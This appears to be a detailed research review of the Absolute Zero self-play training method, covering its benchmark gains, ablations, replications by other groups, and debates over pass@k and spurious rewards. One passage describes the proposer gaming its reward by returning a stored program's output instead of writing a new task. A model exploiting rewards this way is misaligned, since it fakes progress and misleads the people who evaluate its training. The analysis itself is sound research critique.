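Zhao and colleagues tried several ways to get harder or more varied tasks, but their bonuses for complicated code and for variety brought no clear benefit. A complexity bonus rewards features like nested loops. The matrix program has many of these, so the bonus could easily encourage more of the same padding.

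The theorem-proving experiments in *CompassPlay* suggest why a variety bonus may have added little. The proposer saw a theorem that the solver had already proved and wrote a new one. With a reward based on difficulty, the share of near-copies fell below 1% by the 40th round, because copies of a provable theorem are usually easy and easy tasks receive little reward. The similarity reward encouraged copying because the theorem in the prompt was also the reference, and the share of near-copies reached 96% by round 75. Multiplying the reward by a novelty score suppressed the copying. A variety bonus may therefore matter mainly when the main reward encourages repetition.

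AZR's prompts also discourage repetition. R-Zero, the self-play method with the 50% target, has no explicit mechanism for keeping its problems diverse, and *OpenSIR* reports that they stayed within a few topics.

The error-prediction task that the group dropped had seemed promising because error messages contain a lot of information about how code is supposed to run. It may have failed to help because a few types of error account for most failures in Python, so the solver can often guess the error correctly.

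The most ambitious attempt to make tasks harder was to have the model build new programs out of old ones. The hope was that each new program would inherit the difficulty of its parts, and that the parts would get harder as training went on. For half of the deduction and abduction proposals, chosen at random, the system picked one to three stored programs and told the model to use them all in a new one. It discarded proposals that left any out.

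The model's shortcut of returning g(x), the output of a stored program g, passes this filter and earns the same reward as g would. If g is still at a good level of difficulty for the solver, the proposer is rewarded again without devising a new task. Zhao and colleagues suggest running the code and penalising any program whose output equals g(x), but they left this for later. That penalty would miss a program that returned g(x) + 1.

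Their design also limited how far difficulty could build up. A new program could combine up to three stored programs, side by side or in sequence, but none of those could itself be a combination. Overall, they saw no significant difference from the simpler method.

### Comments and global variables as hints

Zhao and colleagues also tried making tasks harder by removing information. The model often wrote comments that explained what a function did or recorded its plan as it worked. The researchers reasoned that the solver would have to think more without these comments, so they deleted all of them from new proposals, but performance dropped significantly.

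Their explanation is that in deduction and abduction tasks the proposer can pass information to the solver only through the code, whereas induction tasks also include a separate message. A comment such as "find the longest stretch with at most k different values" lets the solver count along the list instead of simulating every line of the loop. Such a hint can make an otherwise impossible task useful, and the solver may later manage similar tasks without it.

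Deleting comments may also have hurt the proposer. Stored programs serve as examples in later prompts, so removing their comments would make the model less likely to write comments of its own, which it can use to plan its code. Not every comment helps the solver, though. Those in the matrix program mention prime numbers and a "hill-climbing pattern", which have nothing to do with the output.

The drop in scores after the researchers deleted global variables may have a simpler explanation than the two they offer. They report the drop on AZR's own self-play tasks, where a solver will score lower once the answers are gone, even if it is learning just as much. Scores on outside benchmarks would show whether deleting the variables damaged the training, but the researchers give none for this experiment. They kept the global variables in the final system and let the self-play loop adapt to them.

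## How much does the training improve the model, and which parts of the loop matter?

AZR training raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter coding model from 40.2% to 50.4% on nine tests written by people. Most of the gain was in mathematics, although the model had trained only on Python tasks it had generated.

Zhao and colleagues used three coding tests and six mathematics tests. In HumanEval+ and MBPP+, the model writes short Python functions. LiveCodeBench contains harder contest problems, and the ones used here date from May 2023 to February 2025. The mathematics tests are the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the 2023 AMC (an easier American competition), MATH500, Minerva and OlympiadBench. The overall score is the mean of the coding average and the mathematics average, so each coding test counts twice as much as each mathematics test.

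The tests used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token instead of drawing one at random. This makes the results repeatable, but the model gets only one attempt at each question, and some of the tests are short. The AIME has 30 questions, so a single answer changes the AIME score by 3.3 points, the mathematics average by 0.56 and the overall score by 0.28.

The scores are now useful mainly for showing how much the training changed each model's performance from its own starting point. As absolute results, they are out of date. The starting models come from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, released in 2024, and the best 7-billion-parameter AZR model scored 20.0% on the 2024 AIME, far below DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 77.9%.

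### The 7-billion-parameter models

The main comparison sets two AZR models against others of the same size that learned from human problems:

| Model | Starting model | Human problems | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, untrained | | | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| AZR | Coder | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| AceCoder-Rule | Coder | 22,000 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
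| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | | | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| AZR | Plain | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Plain | 8,500 | 54.0 | 38.5 | 46.3 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Plain | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| CodeR1-12k | Instruct | 12,000 | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |
| PRIME-Zero | Math | 484,000 | 37.2 | 45.8 | 41.5 |

AZR's coder model has the highest overall score, 1.8 points above Open-Reasoner-Zero. That lead partly reflects the choice of starting model. Open-Reasoner-Zero started from the plain Qwen2.5-7B, and the AZR model that started from the same model scored 1.8 points lower than Open-Reasoner-Zero. The lead also depends on how the tests are weighted. If all nine counted equally, AZR's coder model would score 46.6 and Open-Reasoner-Zero 46.3, a difference of about one correct AIME answer.

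In mathematics alone, AZR's coder model scored 39.1, behind Open-Reasoner-Zero at 41.6, Oat-Zero at 44.3 and PRIME-Zero at 45.8. All three rivals had trained on human mathematics problems, and the last two also started from a model specialised in mathematics. The safest conclusion is that AZR was competitive with methods that use thousands of human problems, which is still striking for a method that uses none. The plain AZR model also matched Qwen's instruction-tuned version of the same base model, which scored 46.7 after training on about a million worked examples and 150,000 reinforcement-learning problems.

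Zhao and colleagues emphasize the transfer from code to mathematics. Their two AZR models gained 10.9 and 15.2 points in mathematics, while six models that others had trained on human coding problems gained 0.65 on average. But four of those six started from instruction-tuned models that already scored about 37 in mathematics and had less room to improve. The other two started from the same coder model as the AZR model that gained 15.2 points, and they gained 3.6 and 4.6. AZR's gain was roughly four times theirs, compared with roughly twenty times the average for all six.

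The coder model scored 3.6 points below the plain one in mathematics before training and 0.7 points above it afterwards. Zhao and colleagues suggest that coding skill helps a model gain more from AZR. The coder model did gain more, but its final lead in mathematics amounts to little more than one AIME question.

One coding score fell after training. The plain model lost 1.9 points on HumanEval+, which is three of the test's 164 problems and could easily be chance. A plain 14-billion-parameter model fell further, from 78.0 to 70.7, or twelve problems, even as its LiveCodeBench score rose from 21.7 to 35.2. All three coder models trained with AZR improved on HumanEval+. AZR never checks that an update preserves older skills, so a loss like this can go unnoticed during training.

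A few of the paper's figures are inconsistent, though this doesn't change the conclusions. The text gives the 7- and 14-billion-parameter coder models gains of 10.2 and 13.2 points, which match the underlying scores, but the table of results by size lists 10.5 and 13.5. The main table lists a gain of 22.6 points on MATH500 for the coder model, whose score rose by 18.6. It also lists the coder model as the starting point for PRIME-Zero, while another table lists the mathematics model.

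### Model size and model family

Larger coder models gained more, which Zhao and colleagues take as an encouraging sign for scaling:

| Starting model | Coding gain | Mathematics gain | Overall before | Overall after | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | +3.7 | +7.7 | 35.0 | 40.7 | +5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | +5.0 | +15.2 | 40.2 | 50.4 | +10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | +3.6 | +22.8 | 40.1 | 53.3 | +13.2 |
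| Qwen2.5-7B | +3.2 | +10.9 | 39.8 | 46.8 | +7.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +2.8 | +13.3 | 42.1 | 50.1 | +8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +3.1 | +3.4 | 16.0 | 19.2 | +3.2 |

(The averages for Qwen2.5-14B are calculated from its scores on the individual tests.)

Larger models gain more in mathematics, but the coding gains are about the same at every size, even though the training tasks are all code. Size also matters much less for the plain models, where doubling it added only one point to the gain.

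The 14-billion-parameter coder model's large gain is partly due to a strangely low starting score. Before training, it got no AIME questions right in either year and scored 10.7 on Minerva, against 17.3 for the coder model half its size. A bigger model from the same family should not be worse at mathematics, so something other than ability, such as the way it set out its answers, may have lowered its score, and training could have fixed that quickly. After training, the larger coder model's overall score was 2.9 points higher than the smaller one's.

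The larger models also kept improving for longer. On tests that resemble AZR's own deduction and abduction tasks, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models were still getting better after 200 training steps, while the 3-billion-parameter model seemed to level off.

Llama gained the least from AZR, and it improved more when SimpleRL-Zoo trained it on human-written problems. Its overall score rose by 3.2 points with AZR and 4.5 with SimpleRL-Zoo. The gap was wider on MATH500, where AZR raised Llama's score from 10.6 to 13.2 and SimpleRL-Zoo raised it to 22.2. Zhao and colleagues think that more capable starting models gain more from AZR. That is plausible, because a model gets little useful training if it proposes dull programs or seldom solves the problems. But Llama was the only model from outside the Qwen family, and a weak one, so it is hard to separate the effect of general ability from that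 of Qwen's pretraining.

### What other groups found when they trained AZR

*Absolute Zero* gives one score per model and test, with no repeated runs or error bars, so results from other groups matter a good deal. *CompassPlay* has the most useful ones. Four of the mathematics tests for its three 200-step AZR runs, which also started from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, appear in the original evaluation too:

| Test | *Absolute Zero*, before and after | *CompassPlay*'s AZR runs, before and after |
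|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.0 → 72.6 | 53.4 → 60.7 |
| AMC 2023 | 40.0 → 57.5 | 45.0 → 43.9 |
| Minerva | 17.3 → 36.4 | 18.0 → 26.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 21.9 → 38.2 | 19.3 → 30.4 |

(*CompassPlay*'s final Minerva score is worked out from its five-test average.)

The starting scores are close, but the average gain on these tests is 6.5 points instead of 17.9. Shorter training probably explains some of the difference. *CompassPlay* also averages eleven evaluations late in each run, which reduces the effect of a single unusually high score. Even so, the gains in mathematics fell short of the original ones. Coding scores held up better, rising from 46.6 to 56.9, though two of the three coding tests involve predicting a program's input or output, which AZR practises in training.

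Two groups tried AZR on newer models while testing methods of their own. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, ran the public AZR code on four base models and averaged seven mathematics tests and four of general reasoning:

| Starting model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35.8 | 40.7 | +4.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.0 | 46.5 | +3.5 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 21.7 | +7.0 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 29.4 | +8.9 |

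The OctoThinker models are versions of Llama with extra pretraining aimed at reasoning, so AZR can evidently help models outside the Qwen family. But the size of those gains is hard to interpret. Before training, OctoThinker-3B got 3.5% on GPQA-Diamond, a test with four options per question, where guessing would score 25%. It must often have failed to give a readable answer, and learning to give one would raise its score a lot.

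In *INFUSER*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) also trained AZR on the two Qwen3 models. The smaller one gained 5.2 points in mathematics and physics, 3.5 in general reasoning, 2.0 in coding and 1.9 in medicine. The larger one gained 4.2, 3.2, 2.6 and 0.6 in the same areas. Both groups found a smaller gain in mathematics or overall for the 8-billion-parameter model than for the 4-billion-parameter one, the reverse of the pattern in Qwen2.5-Coder, so "bigger bases yield bigger gains" does not seem to be a general rule. Both groups were comparing AZR with their own systems and had less reason to tune it carefully, but that would not obviously hurt the larger model more. AZR still improved every model's average, though usually by less than in the original paper.

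Those gains do not extend to learning new facts. *SE-Bench* (2026) tests whether a model can learn the contents of unfamiliar programming documentation and use them later. A model trained with Absolute Zero scored 0.0%. Supervised fine-tuning on similar tasks, also written by the model, reached 22.5% on one version of the test and 8.7% on another. The self-made tasks were therefore good enough to learn from, and the failure came from the reinforcement learning. This makes sense because reinforcement learning strengthens answers the model already produces, and a model will hardly ever guess the name of a function it has never seen.

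The smallest reproduction is Wingard's final project for ARENA, a training course in AI safety engineering. Its problems were about inverses in modular arithmetic. For example, the inverse of 3 modulo 7 is 5, because 3 × 5 = 15, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. The team controlled the difficulty by limiting the size of the prime modulus, and chose a range where the untrained 3-billion-parameter model solved about a quarter of the starting problems.

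The gain of about 10 points was on held-out problems of the same narrow kind, so it isn't evidence of transfer to other kinds of problems. Wingard also mentions a finding from around the same time that Qwen models can improve even when the rewards are spurious. The team used a Qwen model and had no time to try another, so some of the gain might have come without useful feedback.

### Removing parts of the loop

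Zhao and colleagues tested which parts of AZR matter by removing them one at a time and retraining the plain 7-billion-parameter model. They lacked the computing power to do the same for other models.

| Version | Coding | Mathematics | Overall | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 | 0% |
| Deduction tasks only | 54.6 | 32.0 | 43.3 | 50% |
| Deduction and abduction, no induction | 54.2 | 33.3 | 43.8 | 57% |
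| No past examples in the proposer's prompt | 54.4 | 33.1 | 43.8 | 57% |
| Solver trained, proposer untrained | 54.8 | 36.0 | 45.4 | 80% |
| Full AZR | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 | 100% |

All five trained versions score within a point of each other on coding. Almost all the differences found in the ablations are in mathematics, which none of the tasks deal with directly.

Training only on deduction, which means predicting a program's output, produces half of the full gain. Adding abduction raises the overall score by 0.5, which could be noise. Then adding induction raises it by another 3.0. Zhao and colleagues conclude that each task type contributes "in a distinct and essential way", but the results support this much better for induction than for abduction. They did not publish results for deduction and induction without abduction, which would have tested abduction's contribution directly.

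Training on fewer task types may have given worse results partly because the model got less practice overall. If the ablations scaled each update with the number of task types, as hjkim00's copy of the training script does, the deduction-only model learned from 128 responses per step instead of 384. A deduction-only run with three times as many tasks per step would show whether this explains some of the shortfall.

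The past examples in the prompt were surprisingly important. When a fixed prompt without them was used to propose deduction and abduction tasks, the mathematics average fell by 5.3 points, about as much as when induction tasks were removed. Zhao and colleagues think the examples help the tasks cover a wider range of problems. Including them takes almost no effort, so they probably give more benefit for the effort than any other part of the loop.

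Chance could account for some of these differences. Across *CompassPlay*'s three AZR runs, the standard deviation was 0.7 points for the coding average and 1.1 for mathematics. If the original runs varied by a similar amount, two runs of the same set-up would typically differ by around 1.5 points in mathematics, and probably by more without the averaging over late evaluations. The drops of more than 5 points from removing induction or the past examples are too large to dismiss as chance, but the 2.4-point drop from leaving the proposer untrained is less certain.

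*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) reports a similar pattern for OPT-Zero, a system in which a model writes and solves optimisation problems. Removing any major part, including the stored examples and the proposer's training, made OPT-Zero perform worse. The largest drops in performance came from leaving the solver untrained and from replacing its detailed reward with a plain right-or-wrong one.

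### How much does training the proposer add?

Leaving the proposer untrained lowered AZR's overall score by only 1.4 points, and Zhao and colleagues accept that training it "may not be the most critical factor for now". They suspect that the two roles interfere with each other, so learning to write tasks slightly hinders learning to solve them.

*CompassPlay* reports a similar result. Its single run without proposer training kept all of AZR's gain in mathematics and 82% of its gain in coding. So two independent groups, using different starting models and partly different tests, have found that training the solver alone gives most of the benefit.

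It could also use much less computation, because the system could skip the trial answers that measure difficulty and generate 384 responses per step instead of up to 1,920. On these figures, a fifth of the generated text would produce about four fifths of the gain. The saved computation could go toward more training steps. Neither study compares the two versions with equal amounts of computation, and full AZR might not do better under those conditions.

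Chae and colleagues nevertheless call the proposer "the critical component for improvement", because it supplies varied tasks that get steadily harder. They base this on the rising difficulty of the questions, and did not report the accuracy of the model they trained without proposer updates. If anything, their test of a 50% target is evidence against the claim, because changing the proposer's reward made little difference.

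The two views are compatible if "the proposer" means the supply of tasks rather than the training of the role that writes them. The ablation without past examples supports this, since a poorer supply of tasks hurt performance more than leaving the proposer untrained did. Even without its own training, the proposer in AZR changes with every update to the solver. A model that gets better at tracing programs may well get better at writing interesting ones, and the examples in its prompt keep changing too.

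When the proposer is a separate model, researchers can freeze it while the solver trains. In *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (2025), this led to consistently lower scores across models and tests. The paper's explanation is that the questions stop getting harder or more varied, and the solver soon has nothing left to learn from them.

Chen and colleagues give numbers for their own system, in which a proposer writes questions about textbook passages. The solver learned from three different proposers, starting from Qwen3-8B each time:

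| Proposer | Solver's gain in mathematics and physics |
|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, frozen | +2.55 |
| 32 billion parameters, frozen | +3.28 |
| 8 billion parameters, trained alongside the solver | +7.23 |

A proposer that adapts to the solver helped more here than a frozen one four times its size. However, the larger proposer did slightly better in general reasoning and also led in medicine, where broad knowledge probably matters more.

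Training the proposer does not always help, however, and can evidently hurt when the training signal is poor. Chen and colleagues reward their proposer for questions that should help the solver with a set of reference problems. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, training the proposer with 800 reference problems gave an average score of 33.54, barely above the 33.15 with a frozen proposer. With only 100 or 200 reference problems, the score fell to 32.14 and 32.41, below that of the frozen version.

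That may be why AZR gains so little from this part of the loop. Its learnability reward measures how difficult a problem is rather than how useful, so following it closely has limited value. With *CompassPlay*'s similarity reward, the model scored 3.4 points higher in coding and 2.3 higher in mathematics than in the single solver-only run, which suggests that the proposer matters more when its reward reflects what is worth practising.

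Liu and colleagues also report that the reward matters. In SPICE, where the model writes questions about documents from the web, an AZR-style reward gave an overall score of 40.7, against 44.9 for one that is highest for questions the model solves half the time. Two things weaken this evidence. The AZR entry's general-reasoning and overall scores are identical to those of the complete AZR system elsewhere in the paper, so the comparison may not isolate the reward. Questions about documents can also be hard because their answer keys are wrong, and a reward for difficulty would encourage such questions, most of which AZR's code executor keeps out.

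### Longer answers

The solver's answers grew longer during training. Abduction answers grew the most, because the model kept trying inputs until one gave the required output. Deduction and induction answers grew only modestly. Induction answers were still generally the longest, because the model had to write a whole program and often checked it against each example in turn. It also interleaved the code with comments that read like a step-by-step plan.

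The trial and error in abduction is consistent with longer answers reflecting more careful reasoning, but AZR's update formula may also encourage length for its own sake. It divides each response's contribution by the number of tokens, so a long wrong answer is penalized less per token than a short one. With an advantage of −2, the penalty per token is 0.02 for a 100-token answer and only 0.002 for a 1,000-token answer. Chen and colleagues replaced this division with a fixed constant in their own system to remove the bias. The effect should be strongest where wrong answers are most common, so it could contribute to the differences in answer length between task types.

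Harder tasks would lengthen the answers too. To help separate these causes, Chae and colleagues compared the trained model with its base model on the same deduction questions. The trained model kept its answers shorter on the easy questions, whereas a bias towards length alone would have lengthened those answers as well. The model therefore seems to have learned, at least for deduction, to use more tokens on the problems that need them.

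## Does the loop teach new reasoning or bring out what the model already had?

AZR training raised the 7-billion-parameter coder model's mathematics average from 24% to 39%. The model may have learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it may have already solved them occasionally and training made it solve them usually. The scores in *Absolute Zero* can't show which explanation is right because they come from a single attempt at each question. A problem that the base model solves in one try out of twenty would probably count as a failure.

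The answer affects how much self-play can improve a model. If training only makes existing abilities more reliable, a longer run can only bring the model closer to a limit set by what it learned in pretraining. The model could keep improving for much longer if training builds new abilities.

### Counting attempts with pass@k

The usual test is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, then

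pass@k = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. The averages over the two problems are:

| Attempts, k | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 10 | 42% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

The trained model does much better on a single attempt, but the base model is ahead from 14 attempts onwards because it can still solve problem B.

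*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, April 2025) reported this pattern across many RLVR models a month before *Absolute Zero* appeared. Four of the researchers also worked on AZR, including Andrew Zhao, AZR's first author. The trained models solved more problems at k = 1, but their base models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On the Minerva mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. In one training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

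With so many attempts, a model can reach the right number through bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Lucky guesses therefore don't explain the result on GSM8K, and they are even less likely to explain the similar result in programming, where an answer has to pass a set of tests.

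The researchers also measured perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text likely. The trained model's solutions had low perplexity under the base model, so the base model already tended to write solutions like them. This test covered only two AIME problems, which is very weak evidence that *all* the trained model's reasoning was already in the base model. A comparison with distillation is more convincing. A model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions stayed well above its base model across the whole range of k, so pass@k can show a wider range of abilities when training produces one.

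Chae and colleagues ran the same kind of test on the 3- and 7-billion-parameter AZR coder models, using HumanEval+, MBPP+ and AIME. The AZR models scored higher at small k and the base models scored higher at large k, but the difference at large k was not statistically significant. Chae and colleagues suggest that AZR preserves the base model's range better than ordinary RLVR does, perhaps because self-play gives the model more varied problems.

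That is possible, but a non-significant difference can also mean the test was too small to detect a real one. The AIME is short, and the 7-billion-parameter coder model already solved about 80% of HumanEval+ on its first attempt, which leaves few problems to gain or lose. The published curves also compare AZR only with its own base models, so the contrast with ordinary RLVR relies on other groups' experiments. The safer conclusion is that AZR showed no sign of solving problems its base model could not, and no clear sign of losing the ability to solve any that the base model could.

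### A proof that the model cannot escape its starting point

Chae and colleagues also give a formal argument that AZR can't exceed its base model's reasoning capacity. They adapt it from Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*. The central idea is a model's support, the set of responses to which it gives a probability above zero. For a question x and a response y, the argument runs as follows:

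1. AZR learns only from responses that the model itself samples.
2. Each update multiplies a response's probability by a weight w and then rescales, so the new probability is π(y | x) w(y, x) / Z(x), where Z makes the total equal 1.
3. Zero times any weight is still zero, so a response with zero probability before an update has zero probability after it.
4. Training starts from the base model, so a response that the base model could never produce stays impossible for the whole run.

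The same steps apply to the proposer and the solver. If every correct answer to a question has zero probability under the base model, AZR will never produce one.

The logic is sound, but its condition almost never holds. A language model computes a score z for every token and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function,

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The model computes each token's probability with an exponential, which is always positive, so every possible text has some chance of appearing, apart from rounding in the computer. AZR's sampling settings in training don't cut off rare tokens either. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this. The theorem would also place almost no limit on AlphaZero, since its untrained network gives every legal move some probability.

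A model's chance of solving a problem can be above zero but too small to be useful. Yue and colleagues point out that if k, the number of attempts, is astronomically large, even picking tokens at random would produce a correct solution. Hitting one particular 100-token answer this way, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, would take around 10⁵⁰⁰ attempts. The practical question is whether the base model produces correct solutions often enough for training to find and build on them.

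Wu and colleagues therefore replace zero with a small threshold, such as 1 in 10,000. In Chae and colleagues' version for AZR, the total probability of all responses below the threshold can grow by at most some factor C in one step. They conclude that it stays negligible, but that doesn't follow for a whole run, because the growth can compound. If C were only 1.02, then 500 steps could multiply the probability by

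1.02⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 20,000

which is enough to turn a chance of 1 in 100,000 into 20%.

The threshold also makes little sense for single responses. If each token in a 300-token answer has a probability of 90%, the whole answer has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. By that standard, nearly everything the base model writes is outside its own practical support. The threshold works better when applied to the combined probability of all correct answers to a question, which is close to what pass@k measures.

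A more serious gap is that the argument treats each question separately. A real model uses the same parameters to answer every question, so an update on one changes its answers to others. AZR relies on this effect, as its AIME scores rise even though it doesn't train on AIME questions.

Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right 40% of the time. It completes the whole solution with probability 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000. Practice on easier problems that use the same steps might raise the success rate to 90% per step, and the model would then complete the whole solution 35% of the time. Much of the dispute is over whether to call this sharpening or a new ability. Both descriptions are fair, because the model could already do every step but could almost never solve the whole problem.

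Near-zero probabilities do matter for arbitrary facts, such as the unfamiliar function names that caused Absolute Zero training to fail on SE-Bench. There are about 209 billion possible names of eight lowercase letters, and practice on other problems doesn't make an arbitrary one easier to guess. The limit is therefore much tighter for facts the model has to be told than for skills it can build from other skills.

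### What longer training adds and loses

Wu and colleagues also tested the idea with up to thousands of attempts per question. For a 14-billion-parameter model called Nemotron, they counted how many questions it could solve before and after RLVR:

| Questions solved | Number |
|---|---|
| Before and after training | 2,418 |
| Only after training | 8 |
| Only before training | 23 |
| Neither | 501 |

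Chance affects these counts. If a model fails all 8,192 attempts at a question, its true success rate could still be as high as 1 in 2,700 at the 95% confidence level. But losses outnumbered gains overall in every model compared. Longer training didn't prevent this. ProRL-v2, a model trained for unusually long, gained 48 questions and lost 175. In a separate 300-step run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the gains on OlympiadBench fell from 13 questions at step 30 to 5 at the end, while the losses rose from 22 to 61.

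Wu and colleagues show that these losses couldn't occur if training only reweighted the answers to each question in the ideal way. Every correct answer would then become more likely by the same factor, so pass@k could never fall. One likely explanation for the losses is interference between questions through the model's shared parameters. Sharing parameters lets practice on Python help with mathematics, but it could also make the model forget how to solve other problems. The paper's subtitle has changed from "Why RLVR May Not Escape Its Origin" to "Why RLVR May or May Not Escape Its Origin".

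Some of the gains are large. In one task, the model must colour the 20 points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. The starting model solved essentially none of these puzzles on the first attempt but 90% of them within 4,096 attempts, which would be about one success in 1,800 attempts if all the puzzles were equally hard. The long-trained ProRL model solved 88% on the first attempt. Under a strict definition, this is still an existing ability, but almost anyone who used both models would say that the ProRL model had learned to do the puzzle.

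The evidence is still mixed. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on a suitable sequence of problems can take a model beyond what its base model can do. This is the more hopeful result for AZR, whose proposer tries to produce such a sequence automatically. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) looked inside models and concluded that RLVR changes which outputs they produce but leaves their internal representations of arithmetic errors largely unchanged. The tests so far don't settle what self-play could do with far more training. AZR's main runs lasted only 500 steps, and Yue and colleagues left open whether much larger runs could surpass the base model.

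### Why gains on Qwen models are hard to interpret

Most of AZR's results come from Qwen models, which can improve even when rewards don't depend on correct answers. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and the model's MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Rewarding wrong answers raised the score by about 24 points. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the improvement they produced must come from something already in the model.

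Part of the explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math often writes Python in the middle of a mathematics answer and predicts what the code would return, although nothing runs it. Co-author Nathan Lambert reports in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that training with spurious rewards raised the share of answers that use code from about 65% to over 90%, and that accuracy rose along with it.

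According to *Spurious Rewards*, random rewards push the model in a particular direction because training clips how far one update can move a token's probability. Without the clip, the random pushes should cancel out. Suppose the limit is 20% either way. A token with a probability of 0.9 can't rise by 20%, because that would take it above 1, so the clip never blocks an upward push. It does block downward pushes once the probability falls to 0.72. For a rare token, the clip blocks pushes in both directions. On balance, random rewards strengthen whatever the model already tends to write.

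This mechanism probably plays little part in AZR, because clipping rarely takes effect there and the rewards aren't random. But a Qwen model's mathematics score can rise by 20 points without the model learning any mathematics, so a large rise is weak evidence of new reasoning.

AZR looks especially open to this doubt because its tasks make the model practise tracing Python in writing, which might simply have strengthened the code habit. But the habit doesn't help every Qwen model in the same way. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) cites an earlier finding that the plain Qwen2.5 model improved mainly by moving away from code and towards ordinary language. Counting how often AZR's models use code in their mathematics answers before and after training would show whether they moved towards code or away from it.

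Memorised answers are another possible source of hidden ability. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable reinforcement-learning results to contamination of the pretraining data with test questions. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) describes how spurious rewards can switch a model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers, and identifies the network layers involved. Older tests such as MATH500 are the most likely to be contaminated. The 2025 AIME is safer because it took place after the release of the Qwen2.5 models. Memorised answers can't easily explain the gains on that test, where the 14-billion-parameter AZR coder model went from 0 to 6 correct answers out of 30 and the plain model of the same size went from 1 to 6.

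Training the coder model on human coding problems improved its mathematics only about a quarter as much as AZR did. If almost any reward could bring out mathematical ability the model already had, the two gains should have been about the same. AZR's tasks evidently contribute something more, though it could be a habit of careful written reasoning rather than a new skill.

### What the Llama and 14-billion-parameter results imply

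Results on Llama partly test whether AZR's gains are specific to Qwen. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by the team behind the random-reward experiments, reports that the benefit seen in those experiments does not generalise to other models. AZR still doubled Llama-3.1-8B's mathematics average, from 3.4 to 6.8, so a peculiarity of Qwen can't fully explain its gains.

The check is weak because the improvement is so small. Llama gets one more answer right on each of the 2024 AIME and the AMC, and Minerva accounts for more than 40% of the total gain. Using Llama also doesn't completely remove the problem of spurious rewards. *Mirage or Method?* found that such rewards worked for a Llama model on two kinds of logic task, which suggests that their effect depends on how well the model and the task match. The Llama result makes it more plausible that AZR teaches something general,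 but gives little reason to expect gains as large as Qwen's elsewhere.

A different doubt is that the 14-billion-parameter coder model's first score may have understated its ability. Its mathematics average started at only 20.2, while the plain model of the same size started at about 28.7. If the coder model really had the same ability as the plain model, its gain would have been about 14 points instead of 23, and more than a third of the published improvement would come from fixing whatever held down its first score.

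A poor match between model and prompt could easily have that effect. *Spurious Rewards* found a meaningless prompt that improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt, with no training. Answer format matters too, and *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) examines how much of RLVR's improvement outside its training subject comes from it. The paper describes a step in Qwen2.5-Math's evaluation code that looks for a letter elsewhere in the text when a multiple-choice answer isn't where the program expects it. This step can give a model credit for an answer that a stricter program would mark wrong.

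Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a claimed gain in reasoning should at least beat few-shot prompting, in which the prompt shows the untrained model some worked examples. *Absolute Zero* doesn't report that comparison for the 14-billion-parameter coder model, though it would take little compute because it needs no training. A pass@k test would also help. Yue and colleagues found that base models often write badly formatted or nonsensical answers when the prompt has no examples, but produce well-formatted, correct ones after enough attempts. If the coder model's trouble was mostly with format, its pass@k should climb quickly as k increases.

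### What "zero data" covers

The more AZR's gains come from abilities that the base model already had, the more they depend on the data that produced those abilities. That makes it important to be exact about the "zero data" in the paper's title:

| Part of the training | Who or what supplies it |
|---|---|
| Training questions | the model |
| Answers to those questions | the Python executor |
| Knowledge of language, code and mathematics | pretraining text and code |
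| Instructions for writing a good task | the researchers' prompts |
| Deduction, abduction and induction as task types | the researchers |
| Checks for valid tasks and correct answers | the researchers and Python |
| First example program | the researchers, though they say it is optional |

The claim is accurate for the first two rows, and this saves work for a developer who has a capable base model but no problem set. The other rows contain a great deal of human knowledge. Human-written tests also influenced the method indirectly, because the researchers used them to judge variants, including the error-prediction task they dropped.

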